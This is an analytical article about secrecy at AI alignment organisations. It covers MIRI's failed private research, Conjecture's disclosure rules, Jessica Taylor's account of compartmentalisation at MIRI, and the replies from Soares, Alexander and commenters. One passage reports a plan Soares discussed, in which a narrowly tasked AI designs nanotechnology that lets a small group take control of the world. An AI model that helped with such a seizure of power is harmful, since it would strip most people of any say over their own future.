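In December 2020, ten months after Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI, Soares announced that the main private project had failed. He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He and Yudkowsky stopped partly because they thought the project was moving too slowly to be ready before AGI arrived.

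Soares and many of his colleagues at MIRI still had some hope for the theory. A few staff tried to rescue the research, while others left or moved to different experiments. MIRI had not become more optimistic about other groups' work, and it expected its next projects to differ from the approaches popular elsewhere.

The failure does not prove that funding the work was a mistake. Donors who had given it a 10% chance of success would have expected it to fail. But as of late 2026 MIRI does not appear to have released the results, so outsiders still cannot tell which of Soares's explanations was right. In a 2018 comment under Bensinger's post, Charlie Steiner doubted that an alternative to neural networks could avoid being very complicated, since any system that recognises pictures of cats has to be. MIRI may have found an answer to this or run into exactly that problem, and researchers considering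 a similar approach would benefit from knowing which. MIRI may have kept the work private because it still had some hope in the theory, but its secrecy prevented other researchers from learning from the failure.

MIRI later said that it knew of no research direction that offered a "significant amount of hope", though several offered a little. Its researchers continued to pursue their own ideas. MIRI (2024) then announced a strategy centred on policy and outreach. This reversed its position in 2018, when Soares thought outreach was no longer where MIRI could contribute most.

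A MIRI employee later answered a forum reader who had asked for a list of the group's outputs and budgets. The employee described a research push in 2020 and 2021 that "didn't pan out", and said MIRI published no exhaustive accounts because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. Donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should therefore send MIRI less money, the employee wrote, while others might reasonably back a group that often failed and occasionally had a large success. By that standard, both Larks, who withheld his donation, and the long-time supporter, who kept giving, were right. But donors who accept frequent failures still need some reason to expect the successes.

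### Conjecture's attempt at accountable secrecy

Conjecture, another AI alignment organisation, later published its internal rules for handling dangerous information, except for details of its information security. It hoped that publishing the rules would let others hold it accountable for following them. The rules cover ideas that might speed up AGI and explicitly exclude information that would merely embarrass the company.

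Staff classify each project as secret, private or public. Only individuals named in a written document may know about a secret project, while specified groups may know about a private one. An appointed coordinator, initially the company's head, Connor Leahy, has access to everything. The staff review the policy every quarter. Anyone, including senior leaders, who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job.

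Conjecture justified such tight limits with a calculation. If 30 people each have an independent 99% chance of keeping every secret, the probability that nobody leaks is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%.

Under Conjecture's policy, a private project can become public only if all its members agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and Evan Hubinger as outside reviewers. MIRI's 2018 announcement required an explicit decision to release a result, but did not set out a comparable procedure or give outsiders a formal role.

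Conjecture's rules make it clearer who decides what to release, and they make it harder to use danger as an excuse for hiding embarrassing facts. They are less help to a donor who wants to know whether the secret research is any good. The outside reviewers see a project when Conjecture wants to publish it, and they judge only whether release is safe, so they may never see a worthless project that stays secret. Conjecture also preferred that people without a need to know not learn how many secret projects existed, so a donor could not work out what share of the budget paid for them.

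## What did Jessica Taylor report about secrecy inside MIRI, and how was she answered?

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to June 2017 and helped write the logical induction paper. In October 2021 she described her time there, including the secrecy, in a LessWrong post, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She had left about seventeen months before MIRI announced its 2018 policy, so her account is not evidence of how that policy worked.

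Taylor was responding to Zoe Curzi, who had just written about the harm she experienced at Leverage Research, a Bay Area group led by Geoff Anders that worked on psychology and had a plan to save the world. Another writer had then said that the norms of established rationalist communities (the social world around LessWrong, MIRI and CFAR) prevented this kind of harm. Taylor thought that was false. She had said little in public before, largely out of fear, and the friendly reception of Curzi's post made it easier to speak.

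### What MIRI restricted

In early 2017 many people around MIRI, including its leaders, came to think that AGI was closer than they had believed. After that, Taylor wrote, MIRI became very secretive. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. MIRI told researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to admit it. They were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (December 2021), she named the executive as Soares, who was her boss.

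MIRI's announcements confirm that it was keeping projects private by April 2017. Yudkowsky mentioned MIRI's attempts to compartmentalise information internally when he commented on Taylor's first post. Taylor is the main source for the exact rule against asking. But Soares did not dispute it in his reply to her, and the corrections from him that she added to her follow-up are about other passages.

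Taylor also wanted to publish a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. She reported that people at MIRI discouraged her, saying that a real conversation about this among rationalists would make AI come sooner. Her account is the only source for what they told her. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous the forecasts were. A forecast does not explain how to build anything, though it might draw money or talent into the field.

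Taylor described concern for reputation, as well as danger, as a reason for secrecy. She wrote that executives discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR. She said people she knew were also discussing possible corruption in rationalist and effective altruist organisations, but they kept much of this off the internet because they worried about public relations.

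Taylor qualified her complaint. MIRI did not press her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, although she said it had pressed people to sign one years earlier, during a legal dispute. She did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or academia. She had done some of her best research there and believed the job had been good for her career.

### Why the silence was hard to question

Taylor's job required her to think about AI strategy, and her colleagues thought some terrible outcomes were relevant to it, including an AI that caused suffering on an enormous scale. She wrote that the main problem, rather than the ideas themselves, was thinking about them while mostly being unable to talk about them, and hearing misleading reasons for the silence.

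Taylor's explanation begins with the belief that ordinary speech about AI could help to destroy the world. If, to use invented numbers, a blog post had a one-in-a-million chance of causing the deaths of eight billion people, its expected death toll would be 8,000. A conscientious person who believed this may feel about publishing the post as they would about killing thousands of people. Taylor called her own state scrupulosity, meaning excessive guilt about doing wrong, and she felt it even about writing mild criticism of MIRI and the community around it.

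If keeping an idea private has the same one-in-a-million chance of preventing researchers from averting the catastrophe, secrecy also causes 8,000 expected deaths. Someone who considers only the harm of publishing will always stay silent. Taylor complained that people constantly encouraged her to think about that harm, but not about the benefits of publishing or the harm of concealment.

The silence then becomes hard to challenge, because a researcher who argues that a rule is too strict has to discuss what it protects, which the rule forbids. Complaining about the rule in public may also seem irresponsible. Taylor argued that people who cannot discuss an institution's limits on speech do not have freedom of speech.

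Readers can judge this part of her argument without deciding how far MIRI was responsible for what happened to her afterwards. Taylor wrote that a psychotic break in October 2017 put her in a psychiatric hospital, and that MIRI's secrecy was one of many contributing factors.

A critical reader of the follow-up objected that Taylor often presented her inferences as things that had happened. She had written, for example, that thinking about extreme AI torture scenarios was part of her job. The reader accepted that such scenarios might matter to MIRI's research but doubted that anyone had asked her to imagine them in detail. Taylor's text supports a narrower claim, that she had to think about strategy and that people at MIRI considered these scenarios part of it. A Bloomberg feature in March 2023, quoted in *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* (2023), repeated the broader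 claim, describing her job as sometimes involving "imagining extreme AI torture scenarios".

### Soares's reply

Soares replied in the comments that he was sad Taylor's time at MIRI had ended badly and that he valued her research. He worried that criticising her account might discourage other people from speaking about former employers, so he kept his reply short. He believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but he recognised some of the conversations she described and felt she had misunderstood him. He recalled regular miscommunication between them before she left.

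Soares's example was a plan that Taylor said he had often talked about. In it, an AI with a narrow task would design nanotechnology that could be used to create a digital copy of a human mind, and a small group could then take control of the world. Soares said this was his best concrete idea, but that he had no great confidence in it and that by "we" he had meant humanity rather than MIRI. Taylor answered that she had not meant to present the plan as fixed or to say that the small group had to be MIRI. She thanked him and edited her post to link to his reply.

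A more serious disagreement came up in December. Taylor wrote that Soares had told her the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available and only had to be put together. He would not explain how, because that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out herself. She had a master's degree and experience in machine learning, and considered the task ridiculous. She concluded that he wanted her to pretend to have dangerous knowledge as a condition of belonging.

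Soares replied that he had not meant to give the claim a high probability and had not expected either of them to produce a workable design. Some commenters thought he had wanted a design that would fail in instructive ways. Taylor answered that people had produced many unworkable designs, so another one would not show that the pieces were already available. She still thought her interpretation had been reasonable at the time.

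Taylor and Soares agree that a conversation like this took place, but disagree about what he meant. Secrecy would have made such a misunderstanding harder to clear up, because Taylor could not ask him to explain his reasons in full. Her conclusion about pretending is her interpretation, and he gives a less sinister one in his reply.

Another correction concerned Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI many years earlier and had become a critic of it. Taylor had written that Soares was unhappy that Vassar was talking to MIRI employees and distracting them from work. Soares said he had been talking about somebody else. Taylor added this to her post and acknowledged that she could not remember who had told her it was Vassar.

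One of her complaints about MIRI's public statements has more support. In 2017 she told Soares that a statement on MIRI's blog was misleading. By her account, he insisted it was not a lie, because "excited" could describe how strong a feeling was rather than whether it was positive. In late 2021 he acknowledged that he had posted what he called "political banalities" on the blog while she worked there. Donors therefore have reason to read MIRI's descriptions of its own mood and progress with care, though Taylor noted that this did not prove he lied to his colleagues.

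### Secrecy between colleagues

Several commenters found it strange that MIRI would keep secrets from its own researchers. One of them accepted that clever ideas about building AGI should stay off the public internet, but thought that people who understood the danger needed to talk freely to get ahead of everyone else, and that having to go through an executive would slow them down. In a group of ten researchers, one busy executive would have to notice which of 45 possible two-person collaborations were worth starting.

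MIRI argued in 2018 that researchers think more freely in closed settings. That argument supports this objection, because a researcher who cannot ask colleagues about their work loses much of that benefit.

Another commenter replied that such secrecy is routine in classified government and military work, where staff may be unable to discuss certain projects or admit that they exist, even within a small group. The commenter did not know how MIRI applied its rules and took no position on whether its information needed protecting.

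Another commenter explained that organisations divide up information even when they trust their staff, because everyone has a small chance of making a mistake and a secret is safer when fewer people know it. Conjecture calculated that 30 people who were each 99% reliable had a 74% chance of avoiding any leak. For five such people, the chance is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The commenter who had called MIRI's arrangement crazy expressed thanks for the explanation and admitted not having thought much about how to design an organisation.

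Classified work is a less reassuring model for looking after staff. A commenter suggested that military and intelligence organisations probably have therapists with whom employees can discuss secret projects. Someone who had done classified work for an American company replied that employees had to report mental health or financial problems to the security office and could lose their clearance as a result. This gave them a reason to hide such problems. Taylor wrote that the best example she could recall of MIRI's leaders looking after her in this respect was a referral to Anna Salamon, the president of CFAR, for advice on the psychological side of keeping secrets. She did not take it up because she did not trust Salamon to put Taylor's interests first.

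Taylor accepted that some secrecy between colleagues could be reasonable, including about which projects existed. She objected that the rule against asking hid only who was working on a secret project, and that nobody could learn much about AI from that. MIRI could have let researchers say they had a secret project without saying which one. Because the rule seemed so badly suited to its stated purpose, she suspected that it served to control people by isolating them, perhaps unintentionally.

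Other commenters offered less sinister explanations. An organisation may need secrecy rules before it has a dangerous secret, because it may recognise the secret too late to set them up. If intelligence agencies came to believe that MIRI was close to building AGI, they would try to steal its work, and if they knew who was on a secret project, they would know whom to target. One commenter had the impression that many MIRI researchers preferred to say nothing because it was simpler than keeping track of what they could reveal. Taylor replied that the rule was compulsory. She makes a good case that a less restrictive rule would have worked nearly as well, but a clumsy rule is weak evidence of a wish to dominate people.

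A friend had told Taylor that stopping people from talking to each other was a standard tactic of abusive cults. The critical reader of her follow-up answered that cults do this to keep members from comparing how the group treats them. MIRI's rule, as Taylor described it, was about research and did not stop her from discussing her treatment with a colleague, though the pressure she reported to protect MIRI's reputation may have made that harder.

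### The comparison with Leverage

Taylor claimed that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. She did not want to argue about which was worse. She pointed out some differences. For example, MIRI, unlike Leverage, had not overloaded her schedule. She also thought Leverage was easier to hold responsible for what happened there, because it had a clearer boundary between members and outsiders.

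Many replies rejected the comparison. A close friend of Curzi's, who had lived with her for the four months before she published her account, thought the comparison cheapened what Curzi had been through. A commenter who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR, though never as core staff, was very confident that the harm at Leverage was more widespread and of a different kind. This person also had friends at Leverage and had once interviewed for a job there. Another commenter guessed that a randomly chosen American would be at least ten times more horrified by life on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than by life at MIRI or CFAR.

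Vanessa Kosoy saw significantly more evidence of bad faith in Curzi's account than in Taylor's. She also credited MIRI with valuable public research and doubted that Leverage had produced any. She acknowledged that an unhealthy organisation can do good work and that good work does not excuse abuse, but she thought good work was some evidence against abuse. Kosoy warned that treating the two cases as morally similar could make people judge MIRI too harshly and Leverage too leniently. Taylor had also written that ordinary companies often harm their employees psychologically. Kosoy, who had long experience in industry, was unconvinced.

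Critics also objected to the timing of Taylor's post, which soon had more than three times as many comments as Curzi's. One commenter had spoken to a couple of people who were thinking of writing about Leverage but had been distracted by the argument over MIRI. This hindered people trying to find out what had happened at Leverage, but neither that nor the evidence that Leverage was worse makes Taylor's description of MIRI less accurate. Someone who had spent six years working closely with CFAR and then MIRI reported a very different experience from hers, but said that this did not make her account false.

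### CFAR's part

CFAR's staff and methods were part of life around MIRI. Its workshops taught techniques for examining and changing one's own thinking, and people used these techniques on each other in conversations they called "debugging". Taylor found many of the techniques useful. But senior people usually debugged junior ones, and she had heard that CFAR mixed these conversations with disputes that could end in someone leaving. MIRI used some CFAR workshops for recruitment, so it paid their direct costs and lent researchers to help run them.

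Taylor recalled that Salamon, who also sat on MIRI's board, had objected that Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head", which would leave people without a shared leader and weaken their motivation. Salamon later said she had been worried about bias, because Vassar's criticism could lower people's opinions of Yudkowsky but not raise them. Taylor included this explanation, but at the time she had thought Salamon mainly wanted to keep people united behind the same leaders.

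Salamon admitted in a comment, which Taylor quotes in *Occupational Infohazards*, that she had "hoarded information to have more control of people" and had been more manipulative than she let on. She added that she had not said things she believed to be false. She also guessed that CFAR was less corrupt than most non-profits of its size and age, and said that nobody had embezzled its money. Her admission is strong evidence about CFAR because she ran it, but it does not show that Soares ran MIRI in the same way.

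### Alexander's reply and Taylor's answer

The most influential reply came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and the author of the Slate Star Codex blog. Taylor had mentioned several mental health crises around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019, and acknowledged that not everyone involved had worked for either group. Alexander attributed the crises to a different social circle, around Vassar, and wrote that Taylor had belonged to it. He said he did not have hard evidence for all of his points.

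Votes from LessWrong readers had given Taylor's post a score above 200 before Alexander replied. By December its score had fallen to 61, while his comment had 382. Yudkowsky thought her post was misleading because it left out Vassar's circle, although he had himself seen very little of what Alexander described. He also noted that the circle treated MIRI's internal compartments as a sign of social control.

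Alexander later added that he had spoken to Vassar, who disagreed with his account. They agreed that the people affected belonged to the same broad part of the rationalist community, and that Vassar might not have been central to it. In the comments on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a friend of Vassar's called Alexander's description unfair, and Alexander defended his concerns.

Taylor wrote *Occupational Infohazards* partly to answer Alexander. She said she had already sensed that people around her were acting harmfully before she talked to Vassar, and that it was a relief to discuss this with him and others. She considered most of Alexander's specific claims false or irrelevant in context. She had misread one of his sentences about when a psychiatric emergency exists, and after he clarified it, she marked the part of her post that relied on her reading as mistaken.

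Readers had good reason to want to know about Vassar's influence on Taylor. She credited him with some of the most helpful criticism she heard in 2017, so his influence is relevant to how she interpreted MIRI's secrecy. But Alexander's explanation of the health crises does not rebut her report of the rule against asking about colleagues' projects.

### What this meant for donors

Taylor argued that MIRI justified asking a great deal of employees and donors by making extraordinary claims about its importance, then withheld the information they needed to check those claims. It said that the information was dangerous, but also kept secret what anyone would need to judge the danger. Larks had described much the same problem as an outsider, and Taylor's account suggests that some of MIRI's own researchers could hardly judge the claims any better. Larks had wondered whether employees might leak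 evidence of wrongdoing, but under the rule Taylor described, many of them would have known little about their colleagues' work.

She also suggested that people can demonstrate secret knowledge without giving it away. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, mathematicians used secret methods to win public contests, so others could see that the methods worked. Taylor pointed out that Soares and others who seemed to claim special knowledge about AGI had not used it to win bets or to persuade people who disagreed with them. Her critical reader replied that if MIRI knew how to build AGI, it would have every reason to keep the outside world from finding out. That is a good argument for hiding a working design, but a poor one for withholding results that would be harmless to reveal, which MIRI's 2018 policy also kept private by default.
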